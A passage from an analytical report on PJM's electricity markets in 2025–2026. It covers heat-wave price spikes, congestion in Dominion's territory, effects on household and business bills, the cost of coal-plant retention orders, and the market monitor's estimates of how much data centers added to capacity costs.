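### What the day-ahead market missed in 2025

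The real-time comparison matters most for Green's argument that the grid is under growing strain, because real-time prices reflect the shortages that actually occurred. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, reports that the highest hourly real-time price across PJM from 1 to 3 July was $1,870. That is only 2% above the highest hourly price in June 2025.

Buyers and sellers in the day-ahead market badly underestimated the June 2025 heat wave. On 22 June the day-ahead price peaked at $125 and the real-time price at $822. The peaks were $289 and $1,334 on 23 June, and $404 and $1,838 on 24 June. In July 2026 the highest real-time price was only about one and a half times the highest day-ahead price. Much of the tripling therefore came from buyers and sellers expecting a shortage in 2026 that they had not expected in 2025.

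The 2025 errors came mostly in the evening. On 23 June, day-ahead prices were about right for the afternoon. The day-ahead price for the hour of peak demand was about $288, and Monitoring Analytics lists a real-time price of $273 for the peak. Prices rose sharply after 7 p.m., when solar output was falling and demand was still high.

Day-ahead prices didn't consistently predict real-time prices in 2026 either. Grid Status found that real-time prices were often lower than day-ahead prices during daytime hours early in the heat wave, higher almost everywhere on 2 and 3 July, and lower again at the peak on 4 July.

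FactSet's three-day average of $348 is harder to compare, but it is unlikely to be triple the average for 23 to 25 June 2025. That average would have had to be only $116. S&P Global reported that traders were paying more than $300 for real-time power over the on-peak hours of 24 June. If those 16 hours did average $300, the other 56 hours of the three days would have had to average about $63, even though one of them reached $1,334 and another $504.

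### Why prices climb so steeply

Near the peak, only the most expensive plants are left to call on, so prices can differ widely at similar levels of demand. Peak demand in 2019 and 2024 differed by less than 1% in Monitoring Analytics' figures, but the price in the peak hour was $37 in 2019 and $385 in 2024. Fuel costs and plant outages also differ between years, so demand doesn't explain the whole gap, but the price at the peak is clearly a poor guide to the size of the peak.

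A short hot spell in June 2026 is a cleaner example. The day-ahead on-peak price at the Western Hub reached $215.63, then fell to $35.58 as temperatures dropped by about 15°F. Energy GPS's *PJM's Summer Heating Up?* (2026) reports that natural gas prices barely moved and attributes the spike to tight supply.

Shortage pricing can push prices far above the cost of running any plant. When PJM is short of reserves, serving one more megawatt of demand leaves one megawatt less in reserve, so the energy price includes a penalty for the shortfall. In June 2025 the price of reserves could reach:

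- $850 per megawatt-hour for reserves available within 30 minutes
- $1,275 for primary reserves
- $1,700 for synchronized reserves, the fast reserves already connected to the grid

At 18:55 on 24 June 2025, PJM was 2,060 megawatts short of its 3,678-megawatt requirement for primary reserves. Five minutes later, the system price reached its $3,700 cap. The highest hourly price that day was about half that, because an hourly price is the average of twelve five-minute prices.

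PJM was short of primary reserves in 78 five-minute intervals during the June 2025 heat wave, or six and a half hours. All of July 2026 had 41 intervals of shortage pricing. July 2025 had 16, according to PJM (2025). By this measure, the June 2025 heat wave was considerably worse than the one that set the record.

Reserve penalties may not explain the highest prices of July 2026. PJM found no shortage of primary reserves during the generation emergency on the evening of 2 July. Demand response can set the price too, and PJM was using it that day. Overloaded transmission lines also raised prices, especially in and around Virginia.

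### Why Dominion's prices were higher

Real-time prices from 1 to 3 July averaged $467 per megawatt-hour in Dominion's territory, $119 more than the average across PJM. Congestion on the lines into the territory caused most of the difference. PJM's penalty for exceeding a line's limit is normally $2,000 per megawatt-hour.

How much the penalty raises the price at a location depends on how much supplying that location adds to the flow on the overloaded line. If supplying one more megawatt-hour to a town puts another 0.3 megawatt-hours on the line, the penalty adds 0.3 × $2,000, or $600, to the town's price. Several overloaded lines can raise the price in the same place, which helps explain the real-time prices Grid Status found at one point in rural Delaware, which often exceeded $4,000. CBRE (2026), a commercial property company, reports prices of $2,500 to $3,000 around Baltimore, Washington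 and Virginia.

During the five-day heat wave of June 2025, congestion also added an average of about $30 per megawatt-hour to Dominion's prices and $22 to prices around Washington. The July 2026 premium was roughly four times Dominion's 2025 figure, although it covers three days instead of five. Congestion had clearly become more expensive, even though the highest PJM-wide real-time price had hardly changed.

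Violations on 230-kilovolt lines rose from 2,312 market intervals in the first half of 2025 to 6,403 in the first half of 2026, according to Monitoring Analytics. In 74% of the 2026 cases, PJM had lowered the line's limit in its software, so its caution may explain part of the increase in local prices.

Torres found that congestion on two lines in Dominion's territory was raising prices at the Western Hub too. Neither line had constrained the real-time market before summer 2026, so a comparison of hub prices between the two summers includes some of the effect of Virginia's transmission problems. The PJM-wide ratio of 3.0 is a useful check because congestion affects the PJM-wide average much less.

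### One hour in a month

The peak hour accounted for about 0.2% of the electricity PJM supplied in July 2026. If the price of all the power in that hour rose from $450.37 to $1,222.75 per megawatt-hour, the average cost for the month would rise by only about $1.50 per megawatt-hour.

The heat wave as a whole had a much larger effect. PJM's average real-time price rose about 73%, from $59 in July 2025 to $102 in July 2026. Without 1 to 3 July, the 2026 average would have been roughly $70, so those three days account for most of the increase. Modo Energy compared each day's four most expensive hours with its four cheapest and found that the same three days accounted for 56% of the month's total price difference. Average demand for the month was 1% lower than a year earlier.

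Comparing June 2025 with June 2026 gives the opposite result. The average real-time price fell from $68 to $61, and the month's highest price fell by 61%, according to Modo Energy (2026). The worst early heat came in June in 2025 but in July in 2026, so neither month alone is a fair basis for comparing the two summers.

### What "triple" can mean for wholesale buyers

"Triple" reasonably describes what some utilities and other suppliers paid for energy in the most expensive hour. At the June 2025 peaks, day-ahead purchases covered about 97% of what customers used.

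Suppose a utility has no fixed-price contracts, its customers use 100 megawatt-hours in the worst hour, and day-ahead and real-time prices both peak in that hour. At June 2025 prices, it pays the day-ahead price of $404 for each of 97 megawatt-hours and the real-time price of $1,838 for each of the other three, or about $44,700. At July 2026 prices, the same purchases cost about $124,000, or 2.8 times as much. The real-time ratio of 1.0 is a better guide to how scarce power was, but the day-ahead ratio is closer to the increase in this utility's cost.

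The claim doesn't hold for longer periods. Over the on-peak hours of 2 July, the price at the Western Hub came closer to doubling. For the whole month, Monitoring Analytics puts the cost of day-ahead energy at $92.82 per megawatt-hour of demand. Its running totals for 2025 imply about $66 that July, so the cost rose by about 40%.

Buyers also get some of the congestion money back. PJM collects more from buyers in congested areas than it pays to the plants supplying them, and credits much of the difference to companies that hold rights to it. In July 2026, these credits reduced the average cost of energy by about $9 per megawatt-hour. A utility in an area where the price was $2,000 may therefore have paid less than that after credits.

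## What customers paid on their bills

Most households on PJM's grid probably paid the same for each kilowatt-hour on 2 July as they had in mid-June. The phrase "paid triple" seems to come from the tripled day-ahead price, which utilities and other suppliers paid for power in a single hour. Whether any of that increase reached a customer depended on the customer's supplier and the terms of supply.

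### Households on default service

Commonwealth Edison (ComEd) is the utility for Chicago and the rest of northern Illinois. The Illinois Power Agency, a state body, plans the power purchases for ComEd's default service. Every July, state law requires ComEd to send the agency five-year forecasts of hourly demand, with high, low and expected cases. ComEd (2025) prepared the forecasts starting in June 2026 about a year before the heat wave.

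In a heat wave, customers use more power than forecast, and someone has to buy the extra power at the spot price. In many other states, the supplier that promised a fixed rate bears this cost. In Illinois, ComEd passes it on to customers through a monthly charge or credit called the Purchased Electricity Adjustment. Plug In Illinois, the state's website for comparing suppliers, describes the adjustment as the gap between what ComEd collects through its published supply price and what the power cost. The adjustment should average close to zero over a planning year.

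Suppose ComEd collects $100 million for supply in a hot month, but the power costs $106 million. If it recovers the $6 million shortfall over 2 million megawatt-hours of later sales, the adjustment is $3 per megawatt-hour, or 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay an extra $2.70. Households that switch to a competing supplier stop paying the adjustment.

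New contracts can have a larger effect than the adjustment. In early November 2025, power for the busy hours of 2027 traded at around $69.90 per megawatt-hour at the Western Hub, according to *PJM Market Update*, a bulletin from the energy supplier ENGIE Resources. By 8 September 2026, the price was near $83.90, or 20% higher, even after falling from recent highs (ENGIE Resources, *PJM Market update*, 2026).

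Costs would rise gradually for a utility that renews a third of its supply each year. If its old contracts all cost $69.90 per megawatt-hour and its new ones cost $83.90, its average cost would be $4.67 higher in the first year and the full $14 higher by the third. The same household would pay about $4.20 more a month in the first year and $12.60 more by the third. These figures probably overstate the increase, because they apply the price for busy hours to nights and weekends too. The July heat wave explains only part of the higher price, because January's winter storm also fell between the two dates and traders were already worried about tight supply in November.

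### Households on an hourly price

ComEd also sells power under a plan called Hourly Pricing, in which the supply price ComEd charges changes every hour.

From 1 to 3 July the real-time price across PJM averaged $348 per megawatt-hour, or 34.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that used 135 kilowatt-hours over those three days would pay about $47 for energy at that price. It would pay about $9 at the year-to-date average of $64 per megawatt-hour, or about $10.50 at the market monitor's January-to-July average of $77.50, which gives more weight to busy hours. A household on a fixed price would pay extra that month only for any additional power it used.

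The example leaves out capacity, transmission and local delivery. It also assumes that the household uses power evenly through the day. Most people run their air conditioning hardest on hot afternoons and evenings, so a real household would probably have paid more than the average price.

Location affects the cost even more. The energy would have cost $63 at the average price in Dominion's territory, $467. But ComEd's territory is at the other end of PJM from the overloaded lines around Virginia and has the cheapest power of any PJM zone. Its real-time price averaged $37.68 from January to July, compared with $99.79 in Dominion's territory, according to Monitoring Analytics. A ComEd household on the hourly plan therefore probably paid well under $47.

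These customers can save money by using less power when the price is high. At the PJM-wide peak of about $1,870 per megawatt-hour, running an air conditioner and other appliances that together drew 3 kilowatts cost $5.61 an hour. ComEd alerts subscribers when the five-minute price has been at or above 14 cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 minutes. Its newer time-of-day rate sets delivery charges in advance for four periods of the day, so the spot price doesn't affect them.

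### Businesses on indexed contracts

A business on an indexed contract pays the hourly market price for power, plus the supplier's fee. A factory drawing a steady megawatt uses 72 megawatt-hours in three days. At $348 per megawatt-hour, its energy for 1 to 3 July would cost about $25,100, compared with about $5,600 at the January-to-July average price.

Businesses can limit this risk because suppliers such as ENGIE Resources also sell fixed-price contracts and "blocks", which fix the price of a set quantity of power. If the factory had bought three-quarters of its power in advance at $70, it would have paid about $3,800 for that block and $6,300 for the rest, or roughly $10,000 in total.

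Costs also depended on which price index a contract used. In the most expensive hour, power on a contract tied to day-ahead prices cost about three times as much as in the June 2025 heat wave, while power tied to real-time prices cost about the same in both summers. A business that bought all its power at day-ahead prices came closest among retail customers to having "paid triple", but only for that hour.

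### Customers of utilities that own their plants

Utilities that still own their power plants sell the output to PJM's market and buy their customers' power from it. A price spike raises both what they earn and what they pay, so much of the increase cancels out.

If a utility's customers use 1,000 megawatt-hours in an hour when the market price is $1,000 per megawatt-hour everywhere, the utility pays $1 million for their power. If its own plants produce 900 megawatt-hours in that hour at a fuel cost of $40 per megawatt-hour, it receives $900,000 for that output and spends $36,000 on fuel. Its net cost is $136,000, or $136 for each megawatt-hour its customers used. State regulators typically let a utility recover the cost of fuel and purchased power through a charge that changes only occasionally, which spreads the cost over many months.

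Congestion weakens this protection. If the utility's plants are on the cheap side of an overloaded line and earn only $300, its net cost rises to $766,000, or $766 per megawatt-hour. Credits for congestion would return some of that. But customers recovered only 55.7% of congestion charges in the 2025–26 planning year, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge*, a local news summary of the market monitor's findings. The monitor thinks they should have recovered $2.2 billion more.

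### The wholesale costs that rose

The total wholesale cost of power in PJM rose from $76.16 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 to $114.50 in the first half of 2026, MyChesCo reported. This includes energy, capacity, transmission and some smaller services. Across PJM, the total rose from $30.07 billion to $46.34 billion, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026). The cost of capacity tripled, from $6.39 per megawatt-hour to $19.61.

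The table compares the first half of each year with July alone, in dollars per megawatt-hour. The July 2025 figures are approximate because they are the difference between the monitor's January-to-July totals and its first-half totals.

| Component | First half 2025 | First half 2026 | Ratio | July 2025 | July 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | 1.5 | $62 | $86.90 | 1.4 |
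| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | 3.1 | $16 | $18.09 | 1.1 |
| Transmission | $18.83 | $19.88 | 1.1 | $15 | $16.88 | 1.1 |
| Total, including smaller services | $76.16 | $114.50 | 1.5 | $96 | $124.30 | 1.3 |

Capacity costs tripled from a year earlier in the first half of 2026 but rose only about 11% in July, because capacity prices reset each June. The January to May comparison is between the 2024/25 price of about $29 per megawatt-day and the 2025/26 price of about $270. By July 2025, customers were already paying the higher price.

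For a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, the capacity part of the wholesale cost rose from $3.65 a month in 2024 to $19.34 a month in the first seven months of 2026. If its supplier passed all of that on, the household was paying almost $16 more every month, whatever the weather. That increase is a much better basis for a complaint about affordability than the price of power in one hour in July.

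The starting point was unusually low, though. David Gardiner and Associates' *PJM Wholesale Cost Updates Based on IMM Data* (2026), a set of charts for state consumer advocates, shows capacity costing $14.18 per megawatt-hour in 2010 and about $12 to $14 from 2015 to 2019. The 2024 figure was the lowest since 2006. Consumer prices have risen by about half since 2010, so the 2026 cost is probably close to the 2010 cost after inflation. The jump was still hard on customers, who were used to cheap capacity. Capacity cost more than transmission in every month from June to December 2025, for the first time since 2019, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

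Capacity costs grew fastest, but energy accounted for about 61% of the first-half increase, compared with 34% for capacity. Much of the increase in energy costs came in the winter. In January, the month of Winter Storm Fern, the total wholesale cost was $191.00 per megawatt-hour, and PJM's buyers paid $15.18 billion, about 50% more than in July. When 2026's spot prices reach customers' bills, January will probably affect those bills more than the record heat.

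This doesn't necessarily mean power plants overcharged. Monitoring Analytics' *MARKET MONITOR FINDS PJM WHOLESALE ELECTRICITY MARKETS COMPETITIVE* (2026), a November press release, reports that PJM's energy market produced competitive results in the first nine months of the year. However, the monitor attributed $7.57 of the first half's average real-time price of $72.54 to factors related to market power, meaning sellers' ability to charge above competitive prices. It is more critical of the capacity auctions, mainly because they included forecast demand from data centers. According to Utility Dive, the monitor estimates that data centers account for 9% of the January-to-July wholesale total through capacity prices alone.

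### What happened to retail prices

Household bills rose much less than wholesale costs. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, put the increase for PJM residents at about 20%. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a model of the grid, and they blame the design of PJM's capacity auctions. Their figure is rounded, covers a large and varied region, and has no stated start date.

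It is plausible, however. According to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*, the total wholesale cost rose 48.9% in 2025, from $55.52 per megawatt-hour. If wholesale costs were half of a bill and suppliers passed on the whole increase, the bill would rise by about 24%. Fixed contracts and utility-owned plants would delay or reduce the increase.

The EIA's average retail prices by state would be a better test, especially if the months after July were compared with the same months of 2025. But these averages combine customers on fixed, hourly and regulated rates. An increase that began in June would also be hard to attribute to the heat wave, because new capacity prices take effect on 1 June.

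On 14 May, seven weeks before the record, ComEd (2026) announced that higher PJM supply costs would probably increase customers' bills that summer. A new discount for low-income customers had saved them more than $29 million by the end of March. In 2025, a separate $10 million fund had helped over 30,000 customers, an average of no more than about $330 each.

### What the emergency orders cost

If the July orders affected prices at all, they probably lowered them, because the emissions waiver added supply. Only retention orders clearly add to bills.

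The owner of a retained plant sells whatever power it produces and asks FERC to let it charge customers for the costs those sales don't cover. *Unpacking the Cost of 202(c) Orders* (Wannier, Baskin and colleagues, 2026), written for the Sierra Club, estimates this net cost at about $550 million a year for the seven plants, or $1.5 million a day, as Howland reported.

The table gives their estimates for four of the plants. Most details on how the plants ran come from *Cost of coal plant emergency orders already more than $300 million* (Feaster, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, which favors moving away from fossil fuels.

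| Plant | Net cost per day | Who pays | How much it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, Michigan | $605,000 | Customers in 11 states, from Montana to Kentucky | Burned 93% of the coal used under the orders through March 2026 |
| Centralia, Washington | $221,000 | Undecided; the owner has asked to charge four Western power organizations | Apparently not at all by mid-May 2026 |
| Eddystone, Pennsylvania | $30,000 | Customers across PJM | Enough to cover its costs in some months |
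| Culley, Indiana | $21,000 | The same 11 states, if FERC agrees | Fully available on 5 of its first 48 days, and not called on those days |

Campbell accounts for about 40% of the total. Consumers Energy reported $290 million in costs and $155 million in revenue for 2025, a loss of $135 million over 223 days. Wannier and colleagues assume that the plant kept losing money at the same rate in 2026. The company later reported a loss of at least $185 million through March 2026, according to Feaster. That is close to $600,000 a day, which supports the assumption.

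The estimate includes the part of Campbell's original investment that Consumers Energy had not yet recovered. Michigan customers would probably have paid for much of that even if the plant had closed, so some of the $605,000 is an existing cost shifted to other states. The estimates for other plants may be too low. The $21,000 a day for Culley, for example, excludes repairs of $16.5 million to $20.5 million that the plant's owner, CenterPoint Energy, said the retained unit needed.

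Eddystone is the only one of the seven plants on PJM's grid. At $30,000 a day, it costs about $11 million a year, spread over roughly 820 million megawatt-hours. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about 14 cents, so retention orders explain almost none of the increase in PJM customers' bills. The orders matter much more in the Midwest, where customers in the same 11 states may have to pay for Campbell, Culley and the Schahfer plant in Indiana.

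The charges also take a long time to reach customers' bills. Feaster wrote in June 2026 that they had not yet appeared, more than a year after the first Campbell order. Consumers Energy applied in January to recover the cost of that order, and did not apply for the second and third until the end of July.

Costs could grow if the department blocks more retirements. The consultancy Grid Strategies, working for four environmental groups, forecast in August 2025 that the cost would reach about $3.1 billion a year by 2028, Utility Dive reported. It assumed that each megawatt of capacity would cost $89,315 a year, based on a dozen recent contracts to keep plants open for reliability. Campbell's net cost works out to about $156,000 per megawatt, although the old investment inflates that figure.

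### What the plants gave in return

Defenders of the orders say the plants made the grid safer. Howland quotes John Moura, the NERC official whose advice Green passes on, as saying that the retained plants have helped collectively. The best example in PJM may be Eddystone in January 2026. PJM's charge for the plant that month was zero, probably because it ran in the cold weather, according to Wannier and colleagues. If so, the market paid enough for its power to cover the cost of keeping it open. That doesn't prove PJM would have cut off customers without it, but the plant was clearly useful.

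The net cost in the Sierra Club's method also leaves out any saving from lower market prices. When a retained plant runs, it can displace a more expensive plant and lower the price for everyone. This saving could be significant for Campbell because it ran so much. Over a longer period, the saving could disappear if companies responded to the lower prices by building fewer plants.

The case is much weaker for plants that didn't run. Feaster found that one of the two retained units at Schahfer sat idle from July 2025 through the end of March 2026. Craig Unit 1 in Colorado had not run under its order by then either. An idle plant can still be worth paying for as insurance, but only if it would start when needed, and Culley's unit was unreliable.

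If a blackout costs customers $10,000 for every megawatt-hour they go without, Eddystone would have to prevent roughly 1,100 megawatt-hours of cuts a year to pay for itself, equal to 370 megawatts for three hours. Campbell would have to prevent about 22,000, equal to running at full output for nearly 16 hours a year when the Midwest would otherwise have been short of power. One bad winter storm could justify keeping Eddystone, but justifying Campbell would take a much more serious shortage, and its defenders haven't shown that the Midwest faced one.

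## How much data centers added to demand and prices

There is stronger evidence that data centers raised PJM's capacity costs than that they raised its July peak or July energy prices, because PJM's market monitor has calculated what recent capacity auctions would have cost without them. Data centers almost certainly raised the peak too, though PJM doesn't appear to have published a metered figure for their demand. The evidence on July's energy prices is much thinner, and the strongest part of it concerns northern Virginia.

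### The record peak

The best available figure for data center demand in summer 2026 is a forecast. PJM assumed 11,993 megawatts of data center load for the capacity auction that covered July, according to Monitoring Analytics. That is about 7% of the metered peak on 2 July. If a quarter of the expected load had not come online by then, the share would be about 5.5%.

It's hard for outsiders to do much better than this. *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), has reported power capacities for only about two-thirds of the US data centers in its data. The share of capacity they use is unknown for all of them.

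Even so, 12,000 megawatts is about twice the demand response that PJM expected on 2 July. Without that load, the unrestricted peak would have been roughly 156,000 megawatts, well below the 2006 record, and PJM might not have needed to ask customers to cut back. This assumes the same power plants would have been available, but owners might have closed more of them if demand had been lower.

Recent data center growth may also be the reason 2 July set a demand record. In PJM's forecasts, data center load rose by about 4,100 megawatts between summer 2025 and summer 2026, while the estimated peak exceeded the old record by only about 2,600 megawatts. But the two forecasts come from different years, so the difference between them only roughly measures the load added.

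PJM's metered summer peak rose from 147.8 gigawatts in 2022 to 162.2 in July 2026, according to Energy GPS. Weather explains some of the increase, but Energy GPS compared evening demand with the temperature in Philadelphia and found that demand is now higher on equally hot days than it was a year or two ago. It attributes much of that increase to data centers, although the comparison can't separate them from other new demand.

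### Steady demand and a peak caused by heat

Data centers raised the level of demand on 2 July, but they don't explain why it was so much higher that afternoon than on an average day. PJM served about 110,100 megawatts in an average hour in July, and the 2 July peak was some 52,600 megawatts higher, mainly because of air conditioning.

Data centers run day and night, so they add a similar amount to demand in every hour. If the forecast was right, they used about 11% of PJM's power in an average July hour and 7% at the peak. They also need more cooling in hot weather, but the effect on their demand is fairly small for modern sites. Charles River Associates' *PJM Data Center Capacity & Peak Demand Forecast* (2026), an independent forecast for PJM, assumes an AI data center uses only 10% more power than its computers do. Doubling that overhead would raise the site's demand by about 9%.

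Average demand in July was about 1% lower than in July 2025, according to Modo Energy, even though the peak was a record. Three very hot days can set a record in a month that is otherwise milder. If data centers added about 4,100 megawatts to every hour, as forecast, everyone else must have used about 5,500 megawatts less than a year earlier. Milder weather could explain a drop of that size, but data centers may also have grown more slowly than PJM expected.

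The rise in demand over the year to date looks more like the effect of steady new load. Through 27 July, average demand rose by 1,721 megawatts in peak hours and by 2,281 in off-peak hours, according to Monitoring Analytics. Air conditioning alone would probably have raised demand more during the day than at night. But rooftop solar lowers daytime demand on the grid, and cold nights in January raised off-peak demand, so data centers are only one of several likely causes. S&P Global (2026) found that PJM forecasts that annual energy use will grow faster than peak demand, which fits the rapid growth of data centers.

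### July's energy prices

Prices climb steeply as demand nears its peak, so removing thousands of megawatts would almost certainly have lowered them. The size of the effect is unclear because no published estimate appears to isolate it for July 2026.

The closest substitute is Kay and colleagues' model of 2021 to 2025. For each hour and region, they found the cheapest combination of coal, gas and oil plants that could meet the demand not covered by other sources. They then repeated the calculation without data centers. The price effect is the difference between the two results in the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour. They found that existing data centers had raised wholesale prices by an average of 2% to 6% nationwide, and by much more in regions where data centers cluster.

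PJM's average real-time price in July was about $102 per megawatt-hour. Removing a 2% to 6% increase would lower it by only $2 to $6, while the actual price was $43 higher than in July 2025. The true effect in PJM was probably larger than the national average, since PJM has the biggest cluster of data centers and supply was very tight there for several hours that month. The model bases prices on the cost of running plants, so it probably misses much of the effect of shortage pricing and overloaded lines. On the other hand, it takes the supply of plants as given, although higher prices can encourage companies to build more.

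About half of July's increase came through a rule called fast-start pricing. After PJM decides which plants to run, it recalculates prices as if certain quick-starting plants could vary their output freely, and includes the cost of starting them. Monitoring Analytics, which thinks the rule distorts the market, found that it raised July's average real-time price from $72.82 to $102.03. The rule had added only $6.97 a year earlier, so the growth in its effect accounts for about $22 of the $43 increase. Data centers may still have contributed to this part of the increase, because higher demand makes PJM start more of these plants, but the same demand would have produced much lower prices under the old rule.

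Fuel costs also raised prices, and they have little to do with data centers in PJM. Monitoring Analytics attributes 35% of the rise in the average real-time price in the first half of 2026 to fuel and 45% to penalties for overloaded lines.

Those penalties are the best reason to think data centers raised energy prices, at least locally. On 26 May, 230-kilovolt lines in "Data Center Alley", the cluster in northern Virginia, exceeded the limits in PJM's software for several hours. Lines feeding the same area were among the most congested in the July heat wave and helped raise prices in Dominion's territory. Those lines would have carried less power if the area had fewer data centers, but PJM's practice of lowering the limits probably caused some of the price increase too.

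### The growth forecasts

PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for about 30 gigawatts of that, according to FactSet. In PJM's capacity auctions, the forecast peak for the year beginning June 2027 was about 5,250 megawatts above the previous year's, and data centers made up nearly 5,100 megawatts of the increase, the American Public Power Association reported. PJM (2026) raised the forecast by only about another 2,000 megawatts for the following year.

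NERC projects that summer demand across the United States and Canada will grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years, a third more than PJM's July peak. NERC relies on forecasts from utilities and grid operators, so errors in those forecasts can carry over into its total.

Demand forecasts are likely to count some projects more than once. Suppose a company wants to build one 300-megawatt data center and asks three utilities for a connection because it doesn't know where it can get power soonest. The utilities may not know about the other requests. If each includes the project in its forecast and PJM adds the forecasts together, the total will include 900 megawatts of demand instead of 300.

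Charles River Associates distinguishes duplicates, where the same project appears twice, from alternative sites that a developer keeps open as options. Duplicates are fairly simple to remove by comparing the lists. Options are harder to remove because each is a separate site with its own application, and the developer may not yet have chosen among them. Other projects will open late, run below their full capacity, or generate some of their own power. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers* counts 1,321 data centers scheduled for construction in PJM's territory from 2026 to 2030, but such a count can't show how many will be finished.

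Charles River Associates tries to correct for this by estimating national demand for computing and limiting the total to what the supply of chips, power and materials allows. Separately, it scores individual projects by how attractive the site is and how ready the developer seems. It uses the national estimate to forecast how much will be built in PJM, and the project scores to forecast where and when.

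This method could also produce a forecast that is too low. If demand would grow from 100 gigawatts to 117 in a year, but suppliers can support only 105, the next year's growth starts from 105. The other 12 gigawatts are permanently left out because the firm assumes that companies become more efficient, delay or give up. If they are waiting for a connection instead, some of that demand will return. The firm also assumes that the power needed for AI training will decline after 2032, partly because it expects developers to have run out of public data. Its August figures were drafts, with final results due on 14 October 2026.

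If PJM buys capacity for forecast data centers that never arrive, everyone else pays for it. RTO Insider, a trade publication, calls such demand a "mirage".

### How the market monitor calculates the cost of capacity

Monitoring Analytics compares each auction with a version that has no data centers in it. The calculation for the auction covering July 2026 works like this:

1. Start with the actual auction, in which suppliers earned about $16.1 billion.
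2. Take all data center load, both existing and forecast, out of the peak forecast. For that auction this was 11,993 megawatts.
3. Run the auction again with the lower demand and the same offers from suppliers.
4. Multiply the new price by the new quantity. Suppliers would have earned about $8.85 billion.
5. Subtract. The difference, $7.27 billion, is the monitor's estimate of what data centers added.

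Most of the cost that data centers added comes from a higher price for all capacity rather than from the extra capacity they needed. Data centers made up about 8% of the expected peak. If PJM had bought 8% less capacity for a total of $8.85 billion, the price would have been roughly $200 per megawatt-day instead of $329.

The table gives results for four auctions. The dollar figures for the middle two come from Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), and those for the latest come from an email that Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, sent to Utility Dive.

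| Year beginning in June | Auction total | Added by data centers | Share of total | Increase over an auction without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $14.7 billion | $9.33 billion | 63% | 174% |
| 2026 | $16.1 billion | $7.27 billion | 45% | 82% |
| 2027 | $16.4 billion | $6.50 billion | 40% | 66% |
| 2028 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% | 62% |
| All four | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% | 86% |

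Price caps in the last three auctions limited how far extra demand could raise the price, so the falling share doesn't mean that data centers were becoming less important. Monitoring Analytics estimates that the auction for 2027 would have cost $26.3 billion without the cap. Data centers' share would then have been about 62%, assuming the cap made no difference to the estimated cost without them.

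Customers had paid only part of the $29.4 billion by July 2026, because the later auctions cover years that hadn't started. From January to July, the total wholesale cost of power was $116.53 per megawatt-hour. The monitor calculates that it would have been $106.05 without data centers' effect on capacity. The difference is $10.48, or 9% of the total and just over half of the capacity cost. That adds about $10.50 to the monthly bill of a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours, if its supplier passes on the full amount.

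The 9% leaves out any effect on energy or transmission prices, as Utility Dive (2026) reported.

The totals include costs that data centers themselves would pay. In Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026), a memo arguing for a separate auction for new data centers, the monitor wrote that data centers had imposed $23 billion in capacity costs on existing customers. That figure matches its total for the first three auctions, which measures the increase in what all buyers pay, including data centers. If data centers paid in proportion to their 8% of the peak, they would cover about $1.2 billion of the $7.27 billion for 2026, leaving about $6 billion for everyone else. Other customers would bear the full amount only if the data centers never came online.

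Some buyers also don't pay the auction price. According to POWER Magazine, PJM cautioned that the $16.4 billion from the latest auction isn't the total cost to customers, because some utilities supply their own capacity or have bought it under separate contracts.

### Where the 63% comes from

FactSet wrote in July 2026 that, according to the monitor, data centers account for 63% of the rise in capacity prices from $28.92 to $333.44 per megawatt-day. But the higher price is from the auction for the year beginning June 2027, and the monitor attributes a 40% share to data centers for that auction.

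The 63% figure is data centers' share of the cost of the auction for 2025. The monitor's annual report attributes $23.1 billion to data centers across three auctions, and subtracting its figures for 2026 and 2027 leaves $9.33 billion for 2025. That is 63% of the $14.7 billion total cost given in PJM's *2025/26 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024). Bloomberg's *Largest US Grid Costs Rose $7.3 Billion Due to Data Centers* (2025) also reports that data centers were responsible for about two-thirds of that auction's cost.

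*Projected data center growth spurs PJM capacity prices*, from the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, cites the right auction but wrongly describes the 63% as a share of the price increase. The $9.33 billion was 63% of the total cost. It would be a larger share of the increase in cost from the year before, because that increase was smaller than the total.

### Other causes of the capacity shortage

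The monitor's calculation shows what would have happened without data centers if nothing else had changed. It doesn't show that they were the only cause. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes its shortfall for 2027 to both data center growth and "global supply chain friction".

When two causes work together, this kind of test can assign the whole effect to each of them. For example, a region might need 100 gigawatts of capacity and have 110. If 6 gigawatts of old plants close and data centers add 6 gigawatts of demand, the region needs 106 and has 104. Removing either change would prevent the shortage. A critic could run the same test on plant retirements or on the slow connection of new plants and might also get a number in the billions, but the results couldn't simply be added together.

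The monitor does test other factors separately. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025), for example, looks at the effect of price limits. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor attributed the tight market "almost entirely" to data centers in June 2025. But in August 2026 it told PJM's members that not all of the increase in capacity costs came from data centers, a claim that is easier to defend.

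Auction rules also matter. When PJM changes how it estimates plants' output under stress, the amount of capacity it counts can change a lot, even if no plants open or close. In the latest auction, the capacity PJM secured from natural gas rose by 5,639 megawatts, mainly because PJM changed how much credit gas plants receive. That increase was not much smaller than the auction's entire shortfall of 6,831 megawatts. Monitoring Analytics has complained that PJM's crediting method raises prices, so it can't consistently claim that demand alone explains them.

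Fuel prices are a much stronger objection to the claim that data centers raised energy prices than to the claim that they raised capacity prices. Fuel accounted for 59% of the rise in PJM's real-time energy price in 2025. A plant that earns more from selling energy needs less from the capacity auction to stay in business.

### Whether capacity would have become expensive anyway

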